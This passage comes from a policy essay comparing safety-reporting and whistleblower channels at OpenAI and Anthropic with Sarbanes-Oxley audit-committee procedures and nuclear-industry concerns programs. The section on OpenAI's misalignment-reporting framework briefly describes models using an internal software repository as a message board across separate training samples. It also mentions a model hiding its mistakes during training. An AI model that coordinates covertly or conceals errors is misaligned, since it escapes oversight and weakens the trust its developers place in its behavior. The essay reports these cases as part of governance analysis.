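But many breaches of the RSP are technical. "The team did not do enough testing" is safe to write but almost impossible to investigate. The engineer can instead name the model, the date and the commitment at issue, and tell the investigator which internal records to look at. The investigator can then read the sensitive material where it is already stored. If that isn't enough to explain the breach, the engineer may have to talk to someone with the right clearance, and could lose their anonymity.

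A company building a similar channel could avoid much of this trouble by adding a second, secure place for attachments on its own systems that the managers whose work is in question can't access. Anonymity would be harder to guarantee there, because companies usually log who uses their systems.

### Complaints about retaliation

The RSP commits Anthropic to protecting people who make reports. Under the February procedure, an employee who suffers retaliation takes the complaint to a manager or to a People Partner, the human resources employee who works with their team.

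Reporting retaliation to a manager can work well for small problems. If a colleague drops an engineer who reported a concern from a weekly meeting, the manager can fix it the same afternoon. It works badly when the manager is retaliating, which is a real possibility if the original report was about a decision the manager approved. A People Partner is a little less involved but may work with that manager every week. An anonymous reporter cannot easily complain to either of them without revealing that they made the original report.

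The wording of the RSP offers a way around this. The policy commits Anthropic to protecting reporters from retaliation, so retaliating against one may itself be noncompliance. The engineer could report it as noncompliance, ask for an investigator other than the RSO, and expect the board to see the report in the next quarterly update. Anthropic could make this route easier to find by having the procedure direct retaliation complaints to it.

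It is uncertain how far the law supports the promise. The December 2025 version described internal reports of RSP noncompliance as legally protected, and AIWI wanted Anthropic to clarify which law it meant. AIWI also could not tell how far the policy covered research partners and other non-employees who work with Anthropic.

Anthropic has also committed not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticize a company, in a way that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

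## How a report travels at OpenAI, and what other AI companies disclose

Anthropic's published procedure covers only reports of breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated January 12, 2026, covers almost anything an employee might want to report, from embezzlement to a dangerous model. It has separate procedures for misconduct and AI safety concerns. OpenAI investigates misconduct and commits to an update within 30 days. Safety concerns get a less formal review with no deadline, but only the safety procedure mentions the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the board committee that can halt a release.

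### When an employee reports misconduct

An OpenAI employee who suspects misconduct can tell a manager or one of several departments, including security investigators. The employee can also use the Integrity Line, the company's hotline, which takes spoken and written reports. Anyone who receives a report and can't resolve it is supposed to pass it to someone who can. Contractors must report to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

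OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days. Staff then check for conflicts of interest and choose a team to lead the investigation, usually from compliance, employee relations or security. If the report is too vague, it may go no further. Otherwise an investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and works out whether anyone broke the law or a company policy.

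The investigator then discusses the findings with human resources and "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. The reporter should get an update within 30 days of the report, unless there are extenuating circumstances, and should be told when the case closes. In some cases, including those about harassment or retaliation, OpenAI may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days later to ask whether anyone has retaliated against them.

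The manager's role is a weakness when the report is about management. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns the investigator, but the policy describes no similar check on the manager who helps decide the outcome. If the engineer reports that a manager approved skipping a safety test, the manager who helps decide the outcome is presumably more senior and may have approved the release. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that the policy has no separate process for accusations against senior leaders.

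Directors may never hear of the case. OpenAI may notify its audit committee, depending on how serious the allegations are, but the policy doesn't specify how serious they must be or who decides. California's SB 53 requires quarterly disclosures to directors, but only for the reports it covers.

### When an employee reports an AI safety concern

OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include unsafe answers from a model, gaps in the launch process and new risks from a model's growing abilities. The concern doesn't have to involve a broken rule or a possible catastrophe. An employee who expected a model to contribute to hundreds of separate suicides would struggle to report this as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but could report it to OpenAI as an AI safety concern.

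OpenAI sensibly prefers staff to raise such concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions, because people need a lot of context to judge them. Employees can still take a concern to the compliance team at any time, directly or through the Integrity Line.

The compliance team reviews the concern with people who know the subject. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. The reviewers are asked to check whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information, not to decide whether the model is safe. If so, the reviewers can treat the matter as a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have handled. They can also send it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the SSC "as appropriate".

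For the engineer, the result depends on what the decision-makers knew. If the manager had told them that testing was complete, the review should uncover the mistake and get the facts to them, perhaps faster than an investigation would. If they knew about the missing test and approved the release anyway, the review could end there, however poor the decision was. The process is therefore better at giving executives missing information than at challenging a bad decision they made with the facts in hand. Only the board can overrule the chief executive.

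The policy also doesn't explain when to involve the SSC. The SAG consists of OpenAI's own leaders, so a concern can go to senior leadership and then to the SAG without reaching a board member. The compliance team tells the person who reported the concern when the review has ended, but has no deadline for finishing it. AIWI observes that an employee who disagrees with the outcome has no appeal and no direct route to the SSC. The policy doesn't forbid employees from writing to the SSC's chair, but it doesn't list that as an option.

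Some people have written to the committee anyway. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the SSC and the SAG after OpenAI dismissed them around the start of October 2026. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, while they said it was for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers.

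### A report that fits both categories

Deliberately skipping a test that the Preparedness Framework requires is both misconduct, because it intentionally violates a safety policy, and a safety concern, because it fails to comply with the framework. The reporting policy has no rule for reports that fit both categories. The compliance team would probably decide how to classify them, since it manages the Integrity Line and oversees the review of reports.

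That choice affects what OpenAI finds out and which directors might hear about it. If the compliance team treats the report as misconduct, an investigator will interview people and collect documents, and the audit committee may learn of it. But the investigation could take a month or more, and the policy doesn't require anyone to reconsider the release in the meantime. If the team treats it as a safety concern, the report can reach the committee that can stop the release, but perhaps nobody will establish who skipped the test and why.

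Intent is a hard test to apply because the engineer usually can't see it. A missing test looks the same whether a colleague forgot it, misunderstood the framework or dropped it to meet a deadline. An investigation is the best way to find out, but under this policy the engineer may need to allege intent to get one. OpenAI does tell staff to report possible misconduct even when they are unsure whether it qualifies, so the engineer can write that the omission may have been deliberate, explain why, and let the investigator decide.

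Intent matters less if skipping the test also broke the law, because OpenAI treats any violation of AI safety law as misconduct. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its published *Frontier Governance Framework*, so if that framework requires the test, skipping it even by accident seems to be misconduct. The engineer should check both that framework and the Preparedness Framework before writing the report.

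It would be best to use both procedures at once for a report that fits both categories, since one is for deciding whether the release should go ahead and the other is for finding out whether someone broke the rules. The compliance team could ask the decision-makers to look at the missing test immediately while an investigator works out what happened. Until OpenAI adopts such a rule, the engineer can ask for both in the report and name the SSC as a body that should see it.

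OpenAI classifies retaliation as misconduct, so an engineer whose safety concern received only an informal review can still get an investigation if a manager punishes them for raising it. The definition covers subtle treatment, such as deliberately isolating someone, but excludes honest feedback and performance management, which is how a manager accused of retaliation is likely to describe a bad review. The policy protects only people who reasonably believed that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needed more attention.

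### How anonymous the Integrity Line is

OpenAI tells staff that it cannot use the Integrity Line's metadata, such as technical records of where a message came from, to identify an anonymous reporter. This assurance protects the reporter only against electronic tracing. Investigators can use the line to ask questions or request a meeting, but the reporter can refuse.

People who give their names have to rely on confidentiality. Worldwide, OpenAI promises to share names only with the few people who need to know them. An appendix for the European Union goes further by requiring the reporter's explicit consent before OpenAI reveals their identity to anyone beyond authorized staff, unless the law requires disclosure. In South Korea, OpenAI may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports harassment.

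OpenAI does not restrict which of its employees can use the anonymous line, so it is open to more people than SB 53 covers. AIWI suggests that OpenAI may be treating all its employees as covered by the law, and recommends that other companies do the same. But being able to use the line does not give an employee the law's protection from retaliation.

### From the 2024 hotline to the 2026 policy

OpenAI (2026) says the Integrity Line opened in April 2024, but the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told senators that it opened in March. The senators had written to OpenAI after press reports that the company rushed its safety work and used exit agreements to stop former staff from criticizing it.

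In a letter dated July 22, 2024, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked how OpenAI handled employees' concerns about safety and cybersecurity (U.S. Senate, 2024). They noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to give whistleblowers a channel, and asked whether OpenAI had one itself and who it reported to.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published a second, more specific U.S. Senate (2024) letter in August. It asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, what the outcomes were, and whether OpenAI had punished anyone who made one. It also asked whether the employee handbook or an employee's contract would prevail if the two conflicted.

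Neither version of the policy that OpenAI has since published answers these questions. AIWI found no commitment in the 2026 version to report regularly to the board, employees or the public on the system's use. It also found no binding language that would let employees enforce the ban on retaliation beyond what the law already provides. The number of reports that reached directors would be more useful to outsiders than any further detail about the procedure.

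The first published version, from October 2024, was three pages long. It already separated misconduct from other complaints, but it called the others "business or policy decisions" and included product launches among them. OpenAI referred those complaints to the teams responsible, so an engineer's objection to a launch might have gone to the people running it. There were no deadlines, and people who gave their names might not hear what had happened.

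The 2026 version is better in these respects. The compliance team now coordinates the response to safety concerns, reports of misconduct have deadlines, and the policy says that concerns may go to the SSC. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old version and judged that the new one at least partly addressed 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy before the recommendations arrived.

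In three other respects, the new wording gives employees less than the old:

- **Unintentional breaches.** The 2024 examples of reportable concerns included any violation of company policy on safe AI development or testing. The corresponding entry in 2026 covers only intentional violations of company policy, along with violations of law.
- **The audit committee.** In 2024, OpenAI described a process for sending certain categories of misconduct directly to the committee. It now states only that it may notify the committee of serious allegations.
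- **Anonymous reporters.** The 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. The 2026 policy promises to respect anonymity but does not repeat the prohibition.

OpenAI may still follow the old rules internally. The last rule would be easy to restore. It matters because a manager can try to identify a reporter from the details of a complaint without looking at the metadata.

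AIWI also compared the new policy with SB 53. OpenAI offers an anonymous channel and forbids retaliation, as the law requires, but the policy does not mention the monthly updates that the law in some cases guarantees to people who report concerns, or the quarterly disclosures to directors. These duties apply whether or not the policy mentions them, but employees who read only the policy could conclude that they have no right to updates on a safety concern.

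### Reporting a model's misbehavior

OpenAI added another procedure on September 16, 2026, for cases when a model acts against its developers' intentions. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track, investigate and publicly disclose these cases. OpenAI released six reports on such cases at the same time. In one, models used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange requests and answers across separate training samples.

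According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those that involve other organizations, take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

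The Raising Concerns Policy gives an employee with a safety concern no timetable and no explicit way to challenge a decision. This procedure provides both, but appeals go no higher than management. Directors may learn of a case when OpenAI publishes it, but they most need to hear from someone other than an executive about the cases that executives have decided not to publish.

The new procedure also covers the behavior of models rather than people. An employee can use it to report a model that hides its mistakes during training. If a manager tells the team to ignore the problem, that falls under the Raising Concerns Policy, and an employee who has seen both should report both.

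OpenAI does not appear to have changed its Raising Concerns Policy since the dismissals in the autumn. Its *Safety* page lists announcements from October 7 to November 9, 2026, and none of the titles refers to the policy.

### What other companies disclose

Much less is public about other companies' channels. In January 2026, AIWI wrote that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published their whistleblowing policies. Its assessment did not mention Microsoft, Amazon or Mistral. AIWI thought companies that published nothing were unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI's. That is a plausible guess, but a company might keep a good procedure private out of caution or habit.

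The law requires some routes to directors, whether or not a company describes them. Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are listed in the United States, so their audit committees must have a way to receive anonymous complaints about accounting. A complaint about a skipped safety test would not normally qualify. Any of these companies that is a large frontier developer must also run the channel that SB 53 requires and make quarterly disclosures to its directors. Mistral, which is based in Paris, comes under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which does not require such disclosures.

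Employees of these companies can usually read internal policies that outsiders can't. Before they need the reporting channel, they should find out whether it takes safety concerns that don't involve lawbreaking, who opens the reports, and whether that person must forward them to a director. A report about an unsafe model sent to a general ethics hotline can end up with someone who has no authority over the model's release.

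The table compares the published procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic with California's minimum for large frontier developers. The minimum also applies to reports at both companies that qualify under SB 53.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: RSP noncompliance | California minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Manager, human resources, legal, compliance, security or the Integrity Line | Compliance team, directly or through the Integrity Line | Compliance team, then the Responsible Scaling Officer or another senior leader | The company decides |
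| Scope | Breaches of law or company policy, but only intentional breaches of AI safety policies | Any risk of harm from OpenAI's technology | Breaches of the RSP | Dangers from catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53's transparency rules |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from covered employees |
| Deadlines | Acknowledgement in 2 business days; update within 30 days | None | None for the investigation | Update every month |
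| What the board sees | Possible notice to the audit committee | Possible escalation to the SSC | All reports in quarterly updates; prompt notice of confirmed material risks | Reports and responses at least every quarter |

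## Complaint procedures run by audit committees

At Anthropic and OpenAI, staff who answer to management handle most safety reports first, and directors hear about them later or, at OpenAI, perhaps never. By contrast, Section 301 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 puts the audit committee of a listed company's board in charge of procedures for complaints about the company's accounts. Researchers have had time to study how such channels work, and the duty now applies to Anthropic, whose shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026.

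### Why Congress gave directors the job

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, warned its chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might collapse in a wave of accounting scandals. Lay chose Enron's usual outside law firm to investigate, although the firm had worked on some of the deals in question. The lawyers saw no need for a wider independent investigation, and Enron went bankrupt that December.

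At the telecommunications company WorldCom, internal auditors took evidence of false accounting to the chair of the audit committee in June 2002. The company disclosed the fraud within weeks. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July in reaction to this fraud and other corporate failures.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained the reasons for the complaint procedures when it adopted its detailed rule in 2003. An audit committee depends on managers and auditors for much of what it knows about the accounts. Managers may have little incentive to report their own questionable practices, and employees may fear reprisals for reporting them. The directors of an AI company are in much the same position when executives tell them that safety testing is complete.

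### What the rule requires

Section 301 works through the stock exchanges. Under SEC Rule 10A-3, which puts the section into effect, an exchange may list a company only if its audit committee establishes procedures for:

- receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing;
- letting employees raise concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously.

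Internal accounting controls are the checks that keep financial records accurate, such as a second signature on a large payment.

The company must deal with accounting complaints from anyone, including suppliers and contractors, but it has to offer an anonymous channel only to its employees. A few commenters on the draft rule wanted to limit that channel to staff who work on financial reporting. The SEC refused, so a machine learning engineer who notices something wrong with the accounts can use it too. California's SB 53 guarantees its anonymous channel to a much narrower group.

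Audit committee members must be independent. They may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company, which rules out its executives. The committee can hire its own lawyers and other experts, and the company must pay them whatever the committee considers appropriate. The SEC worried that a committee would be less willing to confront management if it had to ask management for money.

The SEC left almost everything else to the committees, because a procedure that suits a company with a few dozen employees might not suit a multinational. *Summary of Comments* (Minton, 2003) records that most people who commented on this point agreed, but a significant minority argued that only specific procedures would make the channel independent enough. That minority included several vendors of complaint services, who stood to gain from detailed requirements, and some investor groups with no such interest.

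### How a complaint reaches the committee

Audit committee members are part-time directors and don't take complaint calls themselves. By 2005, vendors were offering to run hotlines and email addresses for them, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005). The article also noted that neither the Act nor the rules specified what a committee had to do with a complaint.

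In a common arrangement, the vendor takes the report, gives the reporter a case number and forwards the report to the company's compliance, legal or internal audit staff. The staff send complaints about accounting to the committee's chair, immediately if they are serious or involve a senior executive, and otherwise in a summary for the next meeting. Most reports concern other subjects. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied a large set of hotline records and found that human resources matters made up the largest group, according to JD Supra's *Report on Whistleblower Reporting*.

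The audit committee is responsible for the procedure, but employees who answer to management often decide which reports it sees. The committee can reduce its dependence on them by having the vendor send every accounting complaint to the committee's chair and the compliance staff at the same time, so that the chair knows about the complaint even if the staff dismiss it.

Even a report that reaches a director can end up with the wrong person. PARI Center's *About That Confidential Employee Hotline* lists ways that investigations fail. In one, an audit committee member passes a complaint to the general counsel, unaware that the general counsel has a conflict of interest. In another, the chief executive or finance chief orders the compliance officer to end the inquiry. At Enron, Lay also chose an investigator with a conflict of interest, and section 301 does not forbid an audit committee to do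 the same.

Lipman argues more harshly in *Improving the Flow of Information to the Audit Committee* that hotlines have mostly failed to persuade managers to bypass the chief executive and finance chief. Managers are the most likely to understand a sophisticated fraud, so a hotline can receive many complaints about supervisors and expenses but none of the reports Congress created it to collect.

### Which AI companies have to comply

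Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been subject to the rule for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share offering (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026) and will have to comply if it lists.

Anthropic set the price of its shares on November 18, and the SEC declared its registration statement effective the same day (Anthropic, 2026). The company is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because its founders hold a majority of the general vote. Controlled companies are exempt from some of Nasdaq's requirements for independent directors, but not from those for audit committees. A newly listed company has up to a year before every member of its audit committee must be independent.

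The Long-Term Benefit Trust will probably have a strong indirect influence on Anthropic's audit committee. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the founders control the vote for only the three directors whom the Trust does not elect. Dario and Daniela Amodei are on the board, but as executives they cannot count as independent. Nasdaq requires an audit committee to have at least three members, so a fully independent one at Anthropic must include at least two directors whom the Trust elected. The trustees themselves gain no right to see the complaints.

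Anthropic's employees will have better access to independent directors for a complaint about revenue than for one about a dangerous model. Only one director must receive a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer, and that director can be the company's president, but the president cannot sit on the audit committee after the first year.

Anthropic also has a board committee for safety and risk. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) notes that the filing gives this committee a role in overseeing the safety and security of models. For safety complaints, it would be the natural counterpart of the audit committee, but the Responsible Scaling Policy's rules for noncompliance reports mention only the board.

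### When a safety concern is also about the accounts

Section 301 does not cover product safety. A company may take all kinds of complaints through one hotline, and many do, but the law doesn't require anyone to show the safety complaints to the audit committee.

Some safety problems do affect the accounts, though, or what the company tells investors.

| What the employee has found | Whether it falls under section 301 |
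|---|---|
| Colleagues skipped a test that only an internal policy requires | No |
| Colleagues skipped a test that the company tells investors it always runs | Probably not, but it may be a breach of securities law |
| A model has injured users, company lawyers expect to pay claims, and nobody has told the finance staff | Yes, because the accounts may omit a loss |
| A business customer can reclaim its payments because promised safeguards never existed | Probably, because the company may have recorded revenue that it will have to return |
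| A model changes billing records and no human checks the changes | Yes, because this is a failure of internal accounting controls |

The injuries to users affect the accounts because US accounting rules require a company to record a loss once the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. An employee who knows about the injuries, and knows that the finance staff don't, has a complaint about accounting even if their main worry is that more users will be hurt.

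Cases like the billing example may become more common. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code. In the same filing, Anthropic says that misaligned behavior inside the company could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems. If those systems include the ones that record sales, a researcher's concern about weak supervision of AI agents is also about accounting controls, and the audit committee must have a way to receive it.

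Statements to investors are a harder case. According to Sharma, Anthropic's filing describes a process in which its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in models, analyzes before each release whether a model could help cyberattackers. If this were the test the engineer's colleagues skipped, the company's description would be untrue of that release, and repeating it in a later report could mislead investors. Whether that broke the law would depend partly on whether a reasonable investor would have cared.

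Audit committees usually review a company's financial reports before publication, so their members have good reason to want to know about a misleading statement on safety tests, even though it is not literally a matter of "accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing". The engineer should quote the sentence in the filing, explain why it is wrong and ask that the report go to the audit committee. Connecting the concern to investors may also help if the company retaliates, since Sarbanes-Oxley separately protects employees who report shareholder fraud.

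A company's broad warnings are less useful to the engineer's complaint than its specific claims. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks to humanity, so an employee could hardly argue that it had hidden the general danger. According to Nolan, it also warned that misaligned models "could undermine" its safety research. If an employee knew that this had already happened, the wording might be a problem, because US courts have found that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already occurred as a possibility.

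### Whether anyone answers

To test whether corporate hotlines work, Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School used them to report four cases of alleged misconduct to nearly 250 firms. *The Difficulty of Being Good* describes the test, and a later version appeared in an accounting journal as *Paper Versus Practice* (2020).

About 50 of the firms, or one-fifth, had obstacles such as a disconnected telephone line or an email address that returned the message, according to a passage from the study quoted in ProMarket. These faults are easy to fix, and the companies could have found them by testing their own channels, but presumably none had tried. A complaint procedure needs more than a working telephone line, though, and this kind of test can't show how a company would treat a real accusation against its chief executive.

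Figures on what happens to reports come mainly from the companies that sell hotlines. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, summarized an older tally by a hotline vendor called The Network and an organization of security executives. It covered nearly 200,000 reports at 500 organizations over four years, an average of about 100 reports per organization each year. Of these reports:

- almost two-thirds came through hotlines from people who had not first alerted anyone in management;
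- 65% were serious enough to warrant an investigation;
- 46% led to some kind of action;
- 10% concerned corruption or fraud.

The tally suggests that hotlines bring in information managers would not otherwise hear, and that much of it is useful. But The Network sold hotlines, and its customers had chosen to pay for one. The 46% also doesn't show how many reports proved correct, because "some type of action" could mean anything from a dismissal to a reminder about the expenses policy.

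### Whether more reports mean less harm

A hotline may receive no reports because employees don't know it exists, but executives often take the lack of reports as a good sign. In *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, an article on the website of the hotline vendor NAVEX, Stubben and Welch recall compliance officers telling them that many leadership teams aimed for zero reports. They also cite a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

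Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, had far better data than earlier researchers. NAVEX gave them anonymized records of nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US firms over about 15 years. NAVEX serves more than half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. The researchers considered a firm's system more active when, for example, more employees took part and their reports contained more information. They compared this activity with the firms' outcomes.

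Welch told JD Supra that firms with more active reporting systems faced fewer material lawsuits and paid less to settle them. According to the anti-corruption research center U4, the study found that firms with more reports also had fewer and smaller government fines. FA Magazine's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right* adds that return on assets rose more at firms with more reporting.

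Stubben and Welch found that firms with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, which is good evidence against treating a large number of reports as a sign of trouble. Misconduct should increase both reports and lawsuits, so something else at the firms with more reports must have more than offset its effect on lawsuits.

The reports themselves could reduce lawsuits. If an employee reports a supervisor for harassment and the company removes the supervisor, it prevents further harassment that could have led to a lawsuit. Alternatively, good management could separately lead to more reports and fewer lawsuits. A chief executive who welcomes bad news will probably hear more of it through the hotline, and will also hire careful lawyers, train supervisors and settle disputes early. Such a firm might have avoided the lawsuits even if its hotline had not worked.

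*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) says that a high number of reports indicates an effort by management to get ahead of problems. It compares a firm with an active hotline to a family whose teenager brings problems to the dinner table. Such a family probably handles problems better, but the parents may be better at many other things too. Likewise, firms with active hotlines may face fewer lawsuits partly because they are better managed in other ways. They were also older and typically more profitable, so they could afford more of the other measures that prevent lawsuits.

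The rise in profitability over time is slightly more persuasive than a comparison at a single moment, because permanent differences between firms can't explain a change. But a new management team could explain it, if the team improved the business and encouraged people to speak up in the same year. Every firm in the data had a hotline, so the study compares firms with more and fewer hotline reports and can't show what happens when a company first installs a hotline.

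*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) used a laboratory experiment, which can separate the effects of a reporting system from those of the company around it. It tested systems in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as it usually is in practice, and found that they may do harm. A plausible reason is that people who see a colleague reported but barely punished learn that misconduct is safe. Participants in a laboratory risk much less than employees do, so any effect may differ in size at work. Still, the result gives companies reason to doubt that a hotline alone will improve anything.

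Reporting probably prevents some harm when managers act on it, and good management probably accounts for much of the rest of the association. Vendors tend to leave out the role of management. NAVEX advertises a paper, *Whistleblowing & Corporate Reputation*, with the claim that organizations with active hotlines see "up to 46% fewer negative news stories". "Up to" allows for any smaller number, including zero, and the claim does not separate the effect of the hotline from that of management.

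### What an AI company can copy

The most valuable part of section 301 is that it puts a board committee in charge of the complaint procedure. An AI company could give this job to its board's safety committee, which is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) at OpenAI and the safety and risk committee at Anthropic. The committee would decide who opens reports, which ones its chair sees immediately and who investigates when the accused is an executive. Compliance staff could still do most of the work, but they couldn't change the rules or end the procedure without asking the directors.

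The company could also give directors who receive safety reports the audit committee's right to hire experts at the company's expense. A director who receives a report that the company skipped a biological weapons test may not know whether the substitute was adequate. With a budget, the director could ask an outside scientist instead of the people who approved the substitute. The company would need to arrange this in advance, since an expert who still has to negotiate a confidentiality agreement and wait for access to the model will be of little use in the week before a release.

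AI companies could just as easily copy the practice of opening the channel to every employee. People who work on billing, customer support or data centers may notice a safety problem, just as an engineer may notice false revenue figures.

Audit committees also depend on outside auditors and detailed accounting rules to handle complaints, and safety work lacks equivalents. An outside auditor examines a listed company's accounts every year and reports directly to the audit committee. The committee can ask the auditor about a complaint, and both can consult the accounting rules. Safety committees have no comparable rules for how much testing is enough. Anthropic's yearly outside review covers procedure, so it would not settle a dispute about the quality of a test.

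The evidence on lawsuits doesn't apply well to AI safety concerns either. Harassment and theft are common at every large company, and hotline records can show a pattern across hundreds of cases. An AI company might receive one report in five years about a model that could help someone make a weapon. Fewer harassment lawsuits wouldn't show whether that report would reach the company's directors or what they would do with it.

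Accounting complaints also allow more time for investigation than safety complaints. If a committee takes two months to confirm that last year's revenue was wrong, the company can still publish corrected figures, but a two-month investigation into a missing safety test may end long after the model's release. Directors therefore need the power to hold the release while they investigate. OpenAI's SSC has that power. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus to leave such decisions to the board.

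A delay also costs money, so Sharma suggests that boards ask the finance chief before each launch how a 90-day postponement would affect cash, customer contracts and staff pay. Directors who already know the answer will find it easier to take an engineer's warning seriously two days before release.

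## Employee concerns programs in the nuclear industry

Nuclear plant operators sometimes have to act on a worker's warning without waiting for an investigation, because the equipment reported as faulty may be what keeps a running reactor cool. US operators have spent decades working out how to act on such warnings and how to stop managers from punishing the workers who give them.

Nuclear plants usually have an employee concerns program, an office that takes safety concerns from workers who don't want to go through their managers. It normally reports to a senior executive, not to the board. Workers who don't trust the company's executives can go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants and can order them to shut down.

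### From the supervisor to the NRC

Suppose a technician discovers that colleagues skipped a test of a backup cooling pump. The simplest course is to tell the supervisor, who may be able to arrange the test the same day.

The technician can also enter the problem in the plant's corrective action program, which tracks each problem from report to repair. Staff rank entries by importance to safety. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the manual for inspecting these programs, tells inspectors to look for a low reporting threshold, so that small problems are entered too. It also suggests asking workers whether a supervisor has to approve an entry, since this requirement could keep some problems out.

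If a problem may affect safety equipment, staff should promptly tell the control room operators, who judge whether the equipment can still do its job. If it can't, the plant's license may limit how long the reactor can keep running without it. The operators can make that judgment without knowing, for example, who skipped a test or why. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published procedures have no equivalent step.

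A technician who is afraid of their supervisor, or who has already reported a problem and seen nothing happen, can go to the employee concerns program next.

The technician can also contact the NRC at any point, by telephone or through a resident inspector, an NRC employee who works at the plant. The agency intends to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC often passes a concern to the company without naming the worker and asks it to investigate and report back.

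The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) reprints the agency's 1996 policy statement on raising concerns without fear of retaliation. In that statement, the NRC expects workers normally to tell their employer before or when they contact the agency. The NRC softened the draft's stronger wording after commenters warned that it might keep frightened workers from contacting the agency at all.

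### Inside a concerns program

Company employees usually run the employee concerns program, under a manager outside the departments that operate and maintain the reactor. They look into each concern themselves or find someone with the right technical knowledge who had no part in the decision being questioned. The company should check safety equipment just as it would for a concern in the corrective action program, so that a worker who wants privacy doesn't have to accept a slower response.

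Workers may be able to raise concerns by visiting the program's office, calling a hotline or leaving a note in a drop box. The NRC advises companies to protect workers' identities and to allow anonymity where appropriate. It also notes that workers need to know where the office is, but that colleagues will notice who goes in if it is too visible. NRC inspectors may read the program's files but may discuss them only with staff who already have access.

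The NRC also recommends a way to appeal, such as a "differing professional opinion", in which an employee formally disagrees with a technical or management decision. OpenAI's safety reviews have no such step.

An employee concerns program has limited independence, because its staff work for the company and may have to tell one senior executive that another is wrong. The NRC says independence can affect a program's success, but it gives more weight to visible support from management and to what employees think of the program. That seems right for everyday concerns, but when the concern is about the executives themselves, their support helps little and the worker needs to go to the NRC.

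### The rules against retaliation

Section 211 of the federal Energy Reorganization Act lets nuclear workers who suffer retaliation for raising safety concerns complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. The department can order the employer to reinstate them with back pay. The standards of proof for employee and employer are much the same as under California's SB 53.

A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids retaliation against workers who raise safety concerns. The NRC can fine a company that retaliates or act against its license, but it can't get the worker's job back. A worker who wants both results has to go to the Department of Labor as well. Protected activities include reporting a possible violation, testifying about one, and refusing to do something unlawful after telling the employer why it is unlawful. AI employees have no federal whistleblower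 statute written for their industry.

The 1996 policy and the 2005 guidance go further than these rules, but they are not binding. The NRC expects every company it licenses to maintain a safety-conscious work environment but doesn't require any of them to have a concerns program. It holds the companies responsible for how their contractors treat workers, whereas SB 53 doesn't cover contractors.

In 2005 the agency was still finding weaknesses at every type of facility it regulated. Nancy Kymn Harvin, who ran organizational development at the Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey, lost her job in 2003. She said the company fired her for demanding action on employees' safety concerns, according to ISHN's *More safety culture problems in nuke industry*.

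The guidance contains a useful procedure for such cases. Before a manager dismisses, demotes or transfers someone, a senior manager can check:

- whether the employee has raised a safety concern;
- whether the proposed action would harm the employee;
- whether the company knew about the concern;
- whether anything connects the concern to the action.

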